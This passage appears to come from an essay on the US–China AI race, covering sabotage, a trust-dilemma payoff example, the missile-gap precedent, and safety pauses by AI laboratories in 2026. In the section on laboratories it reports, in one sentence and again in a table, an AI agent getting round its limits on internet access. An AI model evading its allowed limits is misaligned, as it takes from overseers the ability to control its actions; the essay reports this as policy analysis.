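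Sabotage may not work for long, either. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A country that loses a data centre to sabotage can train the model again elsewhere, probably with better security. But a delay of a few months might be enough for a rival to catch up, so a frightened government could still find sabotage attractive.

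In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, as supporters of a race believe, then rivals have strong reason to attack the project or steal from it. Supporters also expect the leader to spend the final months of its lead on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that no project is perfectly secure and that the leader would not have those months.

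They conclude that great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. An invented example shows how this differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a country, losing and a disaster are both worth nothing, and each country gets 60 if both hold back. If both race, they have an equal chance of coming first.

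| Chance that racing causes a disaster | Value of racing alone | Value to each if both hold back | Value to each if both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70 | 60 | 35 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 25 |

At a 30% risk, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

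At a 50% risk of disaster, holding back is a country's better choice only if it is more than about 71% sure that its rival will do the same. Inspections could help build that trust. Agreement about the size of the risk could also help, because a government that puts it at 5% will race anyway.

The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the prize for winning is high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two falls within certain sizes. America would also have to share technology with a country it now denies chips.

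### Can talk of a race create one?

Governments race according to what they believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may be quite wrong. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The "missile gap" is a closer precedent. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. Washington discovered its mistake by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four of these missiles and America had 40. America kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The Soviet Union caught up by about 1970.

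Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, fears that something similar is happening with AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that Americans announced a race to superintelligence without good evidence that China was in one. China's government seemed more interested in using AI in its economy. But if the US declares a race and restricts China's access to chips to win it, China has a new reason to compete, and the declaration can create the race it described.

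One reply is that the AI rivalry between the United States and China is real. China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company aims to build artificial general intelligence. Softer American rhetoric would not have changed either aim. A government that refused to talk about competition could also miss a real threat.

The Soviet Union was a real rival in 1960, but Americans were wrong to think it had more missiles than they did. Similarly, China clearly competes with America in AI, but it is much less clear whether its leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. A country that only wants better factories might accept limits that a country seeking superintelligence would refuse. The missile gap is an imperfect precedent, because American officials today know that their companies lead by some months. They are more likely to exaggerate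 what China would gain by overtaking them than to think it is already ahead.

Better information would not always calm a race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower was in no hurry to put a satellite into orbit. America launched its own satellite four months later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that prestige mattered in that race as well as security. If prestige also drives the competition in AI, an agreement that removed the military threat might not end it.

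### What the laboratories did in 2026

The laboratories' behaviour gives some idea of how much restraint is possible under competition. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the Armstrong formula, in which a team with no lead takes no safety precautions.

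Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. In 2023 it also promised to define its next level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without publishing the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

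Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work in 2026 that they could have continued. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round its limits on internet access, the company paused most other work with its most capable models and promised to resume training when it was confident in new safeguards. Later that month, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

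| Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos | February to June | Concern about its abilities |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced in August | The July attack |
| OpenAI | Most other work with its most capable models | From September, with no fixed end | An agent that evaded its limits |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | From September, with no fixed end | Researchers' safety concerns |
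| Anthropic | Training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that a company will give up its competitive position for safety. A model that ignores its limits is also a bad product and a legal risk, so OpenAI might have paused even without rivals. It also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

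Amodei says no incident forced Anthropic's November delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. The extra year or two he wants for safety work would be several times longer than that lead.

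Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei described such delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Tech Trenches reports that the company had released new versions of its two best models on 9 November and had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The newsletter also quotes Amodei as saying that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the Mythos delay was the larger sacrifice, although the November one got more attention.

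These episodes show that competitors can hold back for weeks, and perhaps a few months, without a law requiring it, but not that any company would knowingly let a rival pass it. The February change suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to do so, or at least doesn't want to promise it.

Short delays by one company may also do little for everyone else's safety. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down less than it does. If the prize for winning were smaller, they might speed up. Gan adds that the White House accord of September provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

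If OpenAI or Google released a clearly better model while Anthropic was still waiting, Anthropic would face a harder test, because it would have to choose between its safety work and its place in the market.
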